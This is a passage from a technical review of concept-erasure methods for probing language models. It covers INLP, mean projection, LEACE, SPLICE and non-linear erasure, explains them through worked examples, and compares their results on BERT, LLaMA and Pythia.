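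Rozanova and colleagues' concept classifiers left some of the targeted information in place, whereas those of Kumar and colleagues deleted information that did not belong to the concept. In both cases the probe's final accuracy was close to the baseline, so it did not reveal the error.

### Keeping only the probe's directions

Rozanova and colleagues propose a variant called mnestic probing, which keeps only the part of the vector *h* that lies along the directions found by INLP, the part that amnesic probing deletes. If *P* is INLP's final projection, amnesic probing passes *Ph* to the main-task classifier, and mnestic probing passes (*I* − *P*)*h*.

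In the earlier three-dimensional example, the vector was (2, 1, 3) and the first concept classifier had the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Amnesic probing leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3), and mnestic probing keeps (1.2, 1.6, 0), the part that amnesic probing subtracted. After a second round with the direction (0, 0, 1), the mnestic vector becomes (1.2, 1.6, 3). The experimenter measures main-task accuracy after each round to see how quickly it approaches the original level.

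Accuracy rose much more steeply when Rozanova and colleagues kept the directions for the correct answer or the combination than when they kept random directions. It rose nearly as steeply when they kept the directions for the relation. With the context directions, it did not rise dramatically faster than with random ones, and they did not consider the difference enough to conclude that the context directions were critical.

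The weak result for context does not show that the network ignores it. Keeping only the context removes the relation between the phrases, and without the relation no one can tell whether the new sentence follows, even if they know that the context is upward monotone. Keeping only the relation gives a better result partly because the relation is more informative by itself. If the phrases are unrelated, the new sentence never follows.

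Amnesic probing tests whether the network can work without certain directions, while mnestic probing tests whether it can work with only those directions. When a vector contains several copies of the same information, both may be true, which would reconcile the two seemingly conflicting sets of results.

Accuracy must eventually recover as mnestic probing adds directions, so the only informative result is how fast it recovers compared with many random sets of directions. The directions still come from concept classifiers, so they may include features that only correlate with the property. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a concept classifier for negation had learned the main task's directions. Keeping those directions would have preserved accuracy on the main task and made negation look essential.

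### Removal compared with rewriting

Another way to check a removal method is to change the property in the text itself and see whether the model's output changes as it does after removal. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built the *CEBaB* benchmark (2022) for this from restaurant reviews. For each test review, a person wrote a version that differed in one of four concepts. The reference effect was the difference between the model's predictions for the two versions.

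Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, write that many popular explanation methods did no better on CEBaB than a simple baseline that compared reviews with different concept values. They criticise CEBaB because its reviews are short and simple, and because the rewritten versions reflect each annotator's idea of what else should change. For their own benchmark, they instead generate texts from explicit rules about which concepts influence which. In its three data sets, a model predicts violence against nurses from interviews, a disease from a patient's forum post, or the quality of a job applicant from a personal statement.

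To create a forum post, a program chooses a disease and then symptoms that depend on it. The language model GPT-4o writes the post from the symptoms, a template and some facts about the author's life. To create the other version, the program changes one symptom, works out what else changes under its rules, and has GPT-4o rewrite the post with the same template and facts. GPT-4o runs without random sampling, so the versions don't also differ by chance.

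Suppose a model gives migraine, sinusitis and influenza probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for a post that mentions sensitivity to light, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the version without it. The effect of removing the mention is (−0.4, +0.3, +0.1). Toker and colleagues score an explanation method by its error distance, which averages three measures of how far its estimate is from this effect, so a perfect method scores 0. A second score, order-faithfulness, checks whether the method correctly predicts which of two changes raises each disease's probability more. A perfect method scores 1, and random guesses would score about 0.5.

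The removal method in this comparison was LEACE, a formula that makes a concept linearly undetectable with the smallest possible change to the vectors. Toker and colleagues estimated a symptom's effect as the difference between the model's predictions before and after removal. They ran LEACE only on the forum posts and only on three models that they had fine-tuned. The following averages compare it with other methods on the same posts and models:

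| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Find similar posts with the other symptom value, using a model fine-tuned on the task | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Find posts with similar predicted symptoms | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Ask a language model to rewrite the post | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Remove the symptom with LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |

LEACE did worst, and it ordered the effects no better than chance. Its error distance ranged from 0.46 for T5 to 0.87 for Qwen-2.5. It was somewhat better at ranking the seven symptoms by their overall importance to a model, with an average score of 0.619. That amounts to ordering 13 of the 21 pairs of symptoms correctly, when guessing would give ten or eleven.

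The way Toker and colleagues generated the posts may partly explain the poor result. The disease causes the symptoms, so sensitivity to light is correlated with migraine, and a model fine-tuned to predict the disease will represent migraine prominently. Making sensitivity to light undetectable therefore also removes some of the information about migraine, whereas rewriting the post changes the symptom without changing the disease the program started from. Toker and colleagues did not test this explanation, but Kumar and colleagues' experiments involved the same kind of correlation.

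LEACE's score doesn't translate directly into an error rate for amnesic probing. Elazar and colleagues ask whether a model uses a property at all and avoid ranking properties by importance, whereas *LIBERTy* scores the size and order of effects on individual texts. A method could correctly detect whether a model uses a property and still estimate the effects badly.

The reference effects also depend on the method used to produce the second text. On *CEBaB*, asking a language model to rewrite the text gave better explanations than searching for similar texts, but on *LIBERTy*, searching did better. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate the small edits made by *CEBaB*'s annotators, which may differ from the changes that explicit causal rules produce.

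They left LEACE out of the other two data sets because removing a concept has no clear counterpart there. A patient can lack a symptom, so removing "headache" can at least stand for a post by someone without one. A job applicant's race can change in the text, but the benchmark has no applicant without a race to compare with the edited vector. Part of speech has the same problem, since every word has one.

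## The theory of exact linear removal

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a property from a network's vectors if and only if every class has the same average vector. For part of speech, this means that the average vector for nouns must equal the average for verbs and for every other class. Averages are easy to compute and shift, so a single calculation can remove the property, replacing INLP's repeated cycle of training a classifier and projecting.

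### A condition on averages

INLP stops when a new classifier's accuracy is close to the majority baseline. Belrose and colleagues instead use the classifier's loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Logistic regression uses the log loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss can fall even when the classifier's answer stays the same. For example, if a word belongs to a name and the classifier raises its estimate of that from 5% to 40%, the loss on that word falls from 3.0 to 0.9.

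Under their definition, vectors linearly guard a property if, for every convex loss, no linear classifier *Wx* + *b* has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, which gives every vector the same scores. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several predictions is never greater than the average of their losses. The log loss and the loss that support vector machines use are both convex.

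They prove that linear guardedness is equivalent to each of these conditions:

- Every class has the same average vector.
- Every coordinate of the vector has zero covariance with every label.
- Every linear function of the vector has the same average in every class.

It takes only a few lines to prove that equal averages are sufficient. Take any linear classifier and a class *z* with average vector *μ<sub>z</sub>*. Since the loss *L* is convex, the classifier's average loss on the class is at least the loss at its average prediction, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Since the classifier is linear, its average prediction equals its prediction for the average vector. Therefore

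average of *L*(*Wx* + *b*, *z*) over the class ≥ *L*(*Wμ<sub>z</sub>* + *b*, *z*).

If all classes have the same average *μ*, the right-hand side is *L*(*Wμ* + *b*, *z*). This is the loss of a constant guess, because *Wμ* + *b* is the same for every word. Averaged over all classes, the classifier therefore does no better than the best constant guess.

To prove the converse, Belrose and colleagues start from the best constant guess and show that adding small weights can reduce the log loss whenever a class's average differs from the average of the rest. The covariance condition follows because the covariance between a coordinate and a label equals the label's frequency times the gap between the class average and the overall average on that coordinate.

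The condition on linear functions applies to BERT's output step, which computes a linear score for each vocabulary item. After exact removal of part-of-speech information from the final layer, the average score for "the" is the same over nouns as over determiners. But probabilities are not linear in the vector, and a second classifier that receives a first classifier's probabilities can recover some of the removed information.

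### Mean projection

A linear edit *r*(*x*) = *Px* + *b* makes the class averages equal if and only if *P* maps every difference between them to zero. With *k* classes, at most *k* − 1 of these differences are linearly independent, so removing the twelve coarse parts of speech requires deleting at most eleven directions. INLP deleted well over 200.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) had already proposed such an edit, called mean projection, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. It computes the difference between two class averages, *w* = *μ*₊ − *μ*₋, and deletes each vector's component along *w*. The method guarantees linear guardedness by the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, because the two averages differ only along the deleted direction. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues nevertheless describe it as heuristic.

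Haghighatkhah and colleagues chose averages because a support vector machine's direction depends mainly on the points near the boundary, while an average depends on every point. In the six examples that illustrated Kumar, Tan and Sharma's proofs, the difference between the class averages has the direction (0.11, 0.99). Deleting this direction changes none of the main-task classifier's predictions, whereas deleting the slanted maximum-margin direction changes some of them.

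When the experiments were repeated on gender in GloVe vectors, INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds to guard gender, while mean projection needed one projection for two classes. A linear classifier scored 34.14% after mean projection and 34.9% after INLP, both close to the one third expected from guessing among male-associated, female-associated and neutral words.

Word vectors matched human ratings of word similarity better after INLP (a correlation of 0.489) than after mean projection (0.373). Mean projection followed by random projections produced the same improvement, so INLP's gain came from changes in its extra rounds that had nothing to do with gender.

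### The smallest sufficient edit

The theorem determines which directions *P* must delete, but it leaves open where the edited vectors end up. Mean projection moves each vector perpendicularly, to the nearest point with no component along *w*. Belrose and colleagues looked for the linear edit with the smallest mean squared distance between the original and edited vectors. The solution, which they named least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), is

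*r*(*x*) = *x* − *S*⁺*QS*(*x* − *μ*).

Here *μ* is the average of all the vectors. The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract *μ* and multiply by *S*, the inverse square root of the vectors' covariance matrix. This whitens the data, giving every direction a variance of 1.
2. Apply *Q*, a perpendicular projection that keeps only the directions in which the whitened class averages differ.
3. Multiply by *S*⁺, which undoes the whitening.
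4. Subtract the result from *x*.

Belrose and colleagues give an example in which this works better than a perpendicular projection. The label and the first coordinate are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the second coordinate is their sum. The four equally likely vectors are (1, 2) and (−1, 0) with label +1, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) with label −1. The class averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the edit must delete the vertical direction.

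Mean projection sets the second coordinate to zero, which gives a mean squared change of 2. LEACE sets it equal to the first coordinate, which gives a mean squared change of only 1. Both edits remove the label, but LEACE restores part of the second coordinate using the information that the first contains about it. LEACE is an oblique projection here because it moves the vectors vertically onto a slanted line. In general, the perpendicular projection is best only if the deleted directions don't correlate with the ones that remain.

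For a property with two values, and assuming that the covariance matrix Σ has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *c* × *a*·(*x* − *μ*) / (*a*·*c*),

where *c* is the difference between the class averages and *a* = Σ⁻¹*c*. The vector *a* has the same direction as the weights of a linear classifier fitted by least squares. LEACE therefore still contains a classifier, although a formula supplies its weights. The classifier determines only how far to move each vector, while *c* determines the direction of the move. INLP uses its classifier's weights for both.

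Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's vectors for short biographies, with gender as the concept to remove. Deleting one dimension reduced a logistic-regression probe for gender to chance accuracy. A profession classifier scored 77.3% on the edited vectors and 79.3% on the originals.

In amnesic probing, the experimenter usually has a label for every word, which allows an even smaller edit. They can subtract the average vector of the word's class from the word's vector, then add the average vector of all words.

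### A correlated feature under exact removal

Exact removal can still produce a false positive. Suppose each vector has two coordinates, a main-task feature *z<sub>m</sub>* and a concept feature *z<sub>p</sub>*. Each feature is +1 or −1 equally often, and the two agree in 80% of examples. The main-task classifier predicts the label from the sign of *z<sub>m</sub>* alone.

When *z<sub>p</sub>* is +1, *z<sub>m</sub>* is +1 in 80% of examples and −1 in 20%, so it averages 0.6. The class averages are therefore (0.6, 1) and (−0.6, −1). LEACE subtracts *z<sub>p</sub>* × (0.6, 1) from each vector, which leaves (*z<sub>m</sub>* − 0.6*z<sub>p</sub>*, 0).

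To see the effect on probabilities, suppose the classifier uses the first coordinate as its score *s* and computes the probability of the positive label as 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>):

| Original vector | Share of examples | First coordinate after LEACE | Probability of correct label before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 40% | 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| (−1, −1) | 40% | −0.4 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
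| (1, −1) | 10% | 1.6 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| (−1, 1) | 10% | −1.6 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The sign of the first coordinate never changes, so the classifier keeps its perfect accuracy, but its score now varies with the concept. When *z<sub>m</sub>* is +1, the score is 0.4 or 1.6 depending on *z<sub>p</sub>*, whereas before it was always 1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence averages about 0.04, which looks like an effect of the concept even though the classifier never used it.

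Elazar and colleagues' two controls would support the wrong conclusion. If these coordinates belonged to a vector of 768 numbers, deleting one random direction would hardly affect the score, so the damage from LEACE would appear specific to the concept. If the experimenter gave the concept label back, a retrained output step could add 0.6*z<sub>p</sub>* and recover *z<sub>m</sub>* exactly.

The edit leaves accuracy unchanged here only because the classifier's threshold is zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would also get every original example right, but after the edit it would misclassify all the (1, 1) examples, whose score is now 0.4, and its accuracy would drop to 60%. BERT predicts the word with the highest score, so such a shift can change its prediction when two words have similar scores.

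The classifier in LEACE's formula, *a* = (0, 1), already gives *z<sub>m</sub>* no weight, so a better classifier would not help. The difficulty comes from linear guardedness itself. A linear combination *αz<sub>m</sub>* + *βz<sub>p</sub>* has the same average in both concept classes only if *β* = −0.6*α*. After any linear edit that guards the concept, an output that still depends on *z<sub>m</sub>* must therefore also depend on *z<sub>p</sub>*. Exact removal makes repeated projection unnecessary and avoids the slanted directions of maximum-margin classifiers, but the experimenter may still mistake the effect of losing a correlated feature for evidence that the model uses the concept.

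The same example shows why the guarantee is about loss rather than accuracy. The sign of the edited coordinate matches the concept in 80% of cases, so a linear classifier with its threshold at zero would be 80% accurate, against a baseline of 50%. Logistic regression doesn't find this classifier, because the examples the classifier gets wrong lie four times as far from zero as those it gets right, and the two groups cancel out in the average. Accuracy is not a convex loss, so the theorem doesn't rule out such a classifier.

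Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe the same weakness in terms of outliers. A few extreme vectors can pull a class average away from most of the class. They propose replacing the average with a many-dimensional median, which does limit the accuracy of any linear classifier after removal. But this median takes too long to compute for vectors with hundreds of dimensions, so they recommend mean projection in practice.

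### Preserving what the main task needs

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, try to limit the damage with SPLICE, a method that removes all covariance with the concept and leaves the covariance with the main-task label unchanged. They prove that it is the smallest linear edit that does both, provided that, after the vectors are whitened, the directions that covary with the concept and the directions that covary with the task have none in common.

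SPLICE does not prevent the false positive in the example. It turns the first coordinate into 1.5625*z<sub>m</sub>* − 0.9375*z<sub>p</sub>*, which is ±0.625 when the two features agree and ±2.5 when they disagree. The average size of the score is 1, as it was before the edit, but its size still varies with the concept by a factor of four. The average divergence is about 0.05, slightly higher than with LEACE.

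Their second theorem shows when the choice of edit matters. Mean projection (for a two-valued concept), LEACE and SPLICE all delete the same directions and differ only in where they move the vectors. A new linear classifier trained on the edited vectors, without a penalty on large weights, will make the same predictions for all three. The choice should therefore make little difference to the gold-label control, which retrains the output step. It does affect the main measurement, because the output step there is frozen and each edit gives it different vectors.

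For part of speech and word prediction, SPLICE's two requirements nearly contradict each other. If every word had a single part of speech, the average noun vector would be a weighted average of the vectors for "dog", "tap" and all the other nouns. Preserving the covariance with the word would then preserve the differences between parts of speech, so no edit could meet both requirements. Even when an edit can meet both, preserving the covariance with the task may hide a real effect, because the model may use the concept through the correlation that SPLICE preserves.

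### Information that is not linear

After LEACE, the first coordinate in the worked example has four possible values (0.4, −0.4, 1.6 and −1.6), and each occurs with only one value of the concept. A non-linear classifier could therefore identify the concept every time. In Haghighatkhah and colleagues' experiment with GloVe vectors, a non-linear classifier still reached 81.6% after mean projection, compared with 85.0% after INLP.

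Belrose and colleagues argue that removing linear information may be enough for deep networks, because research suggests that these networks represent many features linearly. They doubt that a general method exists for removing non-linear information. Replacing every vector with the same constant would remove the property, but also everything else. They conjecture that no practical method can prevent every non-linear classifier from recovering the property and also preserve the rest of the vector, unless the experimenter knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a vector could contain the property in encrypted form. They suspect that erasing a property is at least as hard as extracting it, which in this case would mean breaking the cipher.

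Some earlier methods transform the vectors with a fixed non-linear function, or feature map, and then remove the property linearly from the result. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this protects only against classifiers that are linear in the transformed space. A classifier that applies another non-linear function can still detect the property. In their tests, non-linear probes scored 8 to 14 percentage points above chance even after the best earlier method was applied.

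Their own method, Obliviator, trains a sequence of small networks to reduce a measure of statistical dependence between the edited vectors and the property. With a suitable choice of functions, this measure is zero only if the two are independent. Obliviator brought the probes close to chance, but it also removed information about the main task, and it removed more when they strengthened the correlation between race and sentiment in a set of tweets. They attribute this to a biased estimate of the dependence.

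Some of the loss of accuracy would remain even with a perfect estimate. In the worked example, an output that is independent of the concept must be positive in the same share *q* of cases in both concept classes. The correct answer is positive in 80% of one class and 20% of the other, so the output must be wrong in at least |0.8 − *q*| of the first class and |*q* − 0.2| of the second, which average at least 30%. Complete removal would therefore cut the accuracy of a classifier that never used the concept from 100% to at most 70%, whereas LEACE left it at 100%. Stronger removal can produce larger false positives of this kind.

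*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves conditions under which a concept can be removed completely without losing any other information. The method trains an encoder to turn each vector into a code, and a decoder to reconstruct the vector from the code and the concept label. If the code is independent of the concept and the reconstruction is perfect, the code contains everything in the original vector except the concept. Training may not meet these two conditions. The theorem also assumes that the remaining content is independent of the concept, and the paper acknowledges that if it isn't, no method can both erase the concept and preserve everything else.

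On BERT's vectors for biographies, the method reduced a gender probe's accuracy to about 56%, roughly chance, while a new classifier still predicted profession with about 74% accuracy. At the same gender accuracy, the paper reports a profession accuracy of about 56% for Obliviator, or 61% when it also used the profession labels. These accuracies are for classifiers trained on the edited vectors. BERT's output step could not use the method's code, because that step was trained on a different kind of vector. The decoder could turn the code back into a BERT vector, but only when given a chosen gender, which would make the edit a counterfactual intervention. Obliviator has a similar problem because it may change the number of dimensions, as *MANCE* (2026) points out.

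*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) describes removals that keep the vector's size. An ideal removal applies a separate reversible transformation to each class, so that all classes end up with the same distribution. The method must classify each vector to choose its transformation, and the theory assumes the classifier makes no mistakes. With a real classifier, some vectors go through the wrong transformation, and the guarantee no longer holds. On the biographies, MUtE reduced profession accuracy from 80.0% to 70.2%.

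Gold labels could replace the classifier in amnesic probing, but they would not determine which transformations to use. Saillenfest notes that infinitely many ideal removals exist, because rearranging the vectors within a class leaves the distribution unchanged. A newly trained non-linear classifier might adapt to any of these removals, but a frozen output step would respond differently to each. He narrows the choice by assuming that changing the concept mostly shifts a vector in a fixed direction.

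*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) also guarantees complete removal, but only if the experimenter knows the distribution of the vectors and the vectors can take only finitely many values. The paper notes that this distribution may be difficult to estimate with little data. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses projections to make the classes' distributions more similar, and warns that more flexible non-linear edits may damage unrelated information.

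*MANCE* restricts the edits made by existing removal methods, linear or non-linear, to the region where the network's natural vectors lie. It reports less damage to other information across a wide range of settings. The constraint could help with frozen networks, which may work poorly on vectors unlike those in their training. It would not separate the concept from correlated features, since natural vectors contain the same correlations.

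## Repeat experiments with more precise removal

BERT loses far less accuracy with exact removal than with INLP, but still more than with random deletion. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared three removal methods on the same visible words. When they removed coarse part of speech from BERT's final layer, word accuracy fell by 21.17 percentage points with INLP, 7.25 with mean projection and 3.94 with LEACE. Two years earlier, Belrose and colleagues had compared INLP and LEACE layer by layer, and BERT appeared to depend on part of speech at different layers under the two methods.

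### One layer at a time

Belrose and colleagues used the same version of BERT as Elazar and colleagues and left the words visible. Their sentences came from the English Universal Dependencies collection, with 18 part-of-speech tags, and they gave each piece of a word the tag of the whole word. In each experiment, they edited the vectors of one layer, ran the remaining layers as usual, and recorded how much word accuracy fell and the loss rose.

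Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, but a new classifier could still beat the majority baseline afterwards. LEACE deleted only 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of tags.

INLP did the most damage at layer 6. With LEACE, BERT's accuracy and loss changed only mildly up to layer 8, and the largest drop came at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues conclude that part of speech affects word prediction mainly in layer 11. They give less weight to INLP's peak because deleting hundreds of dimensions may do damage for many reasons.

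Their random control deleted only 18 directions, so it does not show how much of INLP's damage was general. Elazar and colleagues matched the number of random directions to INLP's at each layer, and found the widest gap between INLP and the random control at layer 11, where LEACE's effect also peaked. The missing correction for general damage could explain why the two INLP studies found peaks in different layers, though they also used different tags and numbers of rounds.

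Layer 11 may still not be where BERT uses part of speech most, because later layers can restore a visible word's part of speech after it is removed from an early layer. LEACE probably makes this restoration easier than INLP does, because it changes so little else in the vector.

### Removing the property at every layer

Belrose and colleagues dealt with this problem by removing the property again at each layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They argue that INLP is unsuitable for it, because so much deletion at every layer would reduce the model's output to gibberish. With LEACE, the procedure is as follows:

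1. Convert a large sample of labelled text into the vectors that enter the first layer.
2. Compute the LEACE edit for these vectors and apply it.
3. Run the layer on the edited vectors to get the vectors that enter the next layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining layer.

*On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024), which applies the procedure to speech recognition, points out that an edit at one layer changes the vectors at every later layer. Computing all the edits from the unedited network and then applying them together would be simpler, but the edits at later layers would not account for these changes.

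Suppose that the vectors for nouns and verbs normally differ only in the first coordinate when they enter layer 2. A layer 2 edit computed from the unedited network would change only that coordinate. But after scrubbing at layer 1, the first layer might recompute the distinction from other features and put it in the second coordinate, which the layer 2 edit would leave unchanged. Computing each edit from vectors that have already passed through the earlier edits avoids this problem.

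Storing the vectors between steps took up to 500 gigabytes in Belrose and colleagues' experiments. Recomputing them for each layer avoids this storage, but computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, checked how well scrubbing worked on small networks they had trained from scratch. They removed information about phrase boundaries or grammatical relations and then trained linear probes on the last layer of the encoder. In almost every case, there was no test sentence in which the probe labeled every word correctly. The most successful probe did so in 9.7% of sentences.

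This is a lenient test of removal, because one wrong word makes the whole sentence count as wrong. A probe that labelled 80% of words correctly would get only about 11% of ten-word sentences entirely right, if its errors were independent.

Kumon and Yanaka also tested whether scrubbing had damaged other information. They trained a probe to translate each content word separately from English into Japanese, a task that requires no grammar. The share of sentences in which the probe translated every content word correctly fell from 90.1% to 88.8% after they removed phrase boundaries, and to 90.0% after they removed grammatical relations. Scrubbing did more damage in one pruned version of the network, where removing phrase boundaries lowered the share by 6.8 points.

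### LLaMA and Pythia without part of speech

Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from two families of language models, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia. Unlike BERT, these models predict the next token from the preceding text, so the tags presumably describe the word the model has just read. The BERT experiments removed the part of speech of the word to be predicted.

For each family, they computed the edits on about 4.2 million tokens of text similar to its training data and tested the models on another 4.2 million. An automatic tagger labeled the parts of speech. As a control, they deleted as many random directions at every layer as the exact methods did.

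They also tried spectral attribute removal (SAL), an older method. SAL deletes the same directions as LEACE, but it moves each vector perpendicularly, without adjusting for correlations with the remaining directions. It also doesn't restore the average, so it sets the deleted components to zero even if they are never close to zero in real text.

The results are in bits per byte, which measure how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A letter of English normally takes one byte. A model that gave each byte of the actual text a probability of one half would score 1. The last column is for a baseline that knows how common each token is but ignores the context:

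| Model | Unedited | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
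| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

For LLaMA 7B, the score of 0.69 corresponds to an average probability of about 0.62 per byte. LEACE lowers this probability to 0.30 and SAL lowers it to 0.11. Belrose and colleagues take the difference between LEACE and the random control as strong evidence that these models rely heavily on part of speech.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the removal method. For LLaMA 7B, the score rises by 1.04 bits with LEACE and by 2.55 bits with SAL, although both methods remove all linear information about part of speech from the vectors they edit. The additional damage must come from other changes SAL makes to the vectors. Belrose and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the effect of part of speech if they had used only SAL.

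The LEACE figures may be overestimates too. After scrubbing with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models predict text worse than the baseline that ignores context. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use the topic of a text and which words came before. These models have evidently lost much more, or no longer work properly on the edited vectors. The random control does not reveal such damage because it deletes only about 17 directions, out of hundreds in the smallest model and thousands in the larger ones.

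### Three methods on the same words

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the final-layer experiments on BERT for dependency labels, fine part of speech and coarse part of speech. They left out named entities and phrase boundaries because they could not get the original data and expected no new insights. Phrase boundaries had been the main example of a property that BERT encodes but does not use, so they did not test that finding with exact removal.

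INLP ran for 19 rounds on dependency labels, 17 on the fine tags and 20 on the coarse tags. For mean projection, they computed one direction per label by subtracting the average vector of all other words from the label's own average. These directions cover all the differences between the class averages, so mean projection deletes the same directions as LEACE, and is in effect the same edit as SAL. Each method had its own control with the same number of random directions. The table gives word accuracy in percent:

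| Edit to the final layer | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.12 | 94.12 | 94.12 |
| INLP | 8.74 | 14.60 | 72.95 |
| Random, matched to INLP | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| Random, matched to mean projection | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
| Random, matched to LEACE | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |

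With both exact methods, removing any of the three properties clearly harms performance more than random deletion, which lowers it by at most 0.41 points. The Kullback-Leibler divergence follows the same pattern. For the fine tags, it is 6.08 after INLP, 1.63 after mean projection and 1.06 after LEACE, compared with 0.02 after the random deletions matched to the exact methods.

The choice of method also changes which property appears most important. INLP does the most damage when it removes dependency labels, but both exact methods do the most damage when they remove fine tags. The exact methods compare these two properties more fairly because the properties have similar numbers of labels (41 and 45), whereas the amount INLP deletes depends on how many rounds it runs.

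### Whether INLP fails its own control

For dependency labels and the fine tags, random deletion did more harm than INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP cannot establish a causal link between these properties and BERT's predictions. But random deletion, the control, was a much harsher edit than the INLP edit it was meant to match.

The control for dependency labels deleted 779 random directions from vectors with only 768 dimensions, so nothing was left. INLP also deleted 779 directions, but they overlapped, so some dimensions survived. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured this with the rank of the edited vectors, the number of independent directions they occupy. The rank fell from 739 before the edit to 110 after it, so INLP deleted at most 658 of the 768 dimensions.

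A fair control would delete 658 random dimensions. Elazar and colleagues had found that BERT still got 12.31% of words right after they deleted 738 random dimensions, so deleting only 658 should leave accuracy even further above the 8.74% that remained after INLP. For the fine tags, INLP deleted at most 646 dimensions and left accuracy at 14.60%. Elazar and colleagues' random deletions left 56.47% after 585 dimensions, so INLP would probably lower accuracy more than a fair control here too.

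The same miscounting explains much of the apparent failure to reproduce the original result for the fine tags. Accuracy after INLP was similar in the two studies, at 12.31% in the original and 14.60% in the repeat. But control accuracy fell from 56.47% to 4.86% because INLP ran for 17 rounds instead of 13, which raised the number of random directions from 585 to 765.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues write that INLP needed more rounds than in the original experiments, which they attribute to random factors such as the classifiers' starting weights. For the coarse tags, however, it ran for 20 rounds instead of 22. Word accuracy after removing those tags was 72.95%, compared with 61.92% in the original. They report one run per experiment but say that other runs gave similar results.

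Rank is an imprecise measure here. After mean projection removed the coarse tags, the measured rank rose by 17, although a projection cannot raise rank in exact arithmetic. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues suggest that the projection removed noise. The software they used counts a direction only if the vectors vary along it by more than a threshold, which depends on the strongest direction. Mean projection may have weakened the strongest direction and so lowered the threshold, which would let the software count more directions.

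### A stricter control for the exact methods

The exact methods have the opposite problem, since their random controls are very easy to pass. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each vector before and after the edit. It is 1 if the edit leaves the vector's direction unchanged and 0 if the two vectors are perpendicular:

| Edit | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
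|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Mean projection | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| LEACE | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Random, matched to mean projection | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Mean projection changes the vectors much more than its control does, although both remove the same number of directions. This is because each vector has larger components along the directions that separate the class averages than along random directions.

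Another of their experiments provides a stricter control. Deleting 240 random directions, the control for INLP on the coarse tags, gives a cosine similarity of 0.83, the same as mean projection for dependency labels. Accuracy is 90.21% after the random deletion but 79.49% after mean projection, so the greater harm from mean projection isn't just a result of changing the vectors more.

LEACE also passes this comparison for dependency labels and fine tags, since it lowers accuracy more than deleting the 240 random directions does, while changing the vectors less. The result is closer for coarse tags, where LEACE leaves accuracy at 90.18%, almost the same as the random deletion, but changes the vectors somewhat less. A control that matched LEACE's cosine similarity of 0.89 would probably lower accuracy slightly less than LEACE does, but the gap would be much smaller than with the original control.

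### Restoring the labels

In the gold-label control, the models edited with mean projection or LEACE did better than the unedited BERT, whose accuracy was 94.12%:

| Word accuracy with gold labels | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| After INLP | 87.06% | 92.23% | 96.56% |
| After mean projection | 96.75% | 96.81% | 96.80% |
| After LEACE | 96.58% | 96.83% | 96.79% |

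Dobrzeniecka and colleagues see this as evidence that the exact methods removed the properties more precisely. The difference is large for dependency labels, where INLP deleted most of the vector space. For the coarse tags, all three methods give nearly the same result, so the control provides little reason to prefer one.

With a retrained output step, accuracy after mean projection is within 0.17 points of accuracy after LEACE, although the two methods affected BERT's original output step quite differently. The theory of Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters predicts this similarity after retraining. The control therefore cannot show which edit gives the better estimate of what the original output step does.

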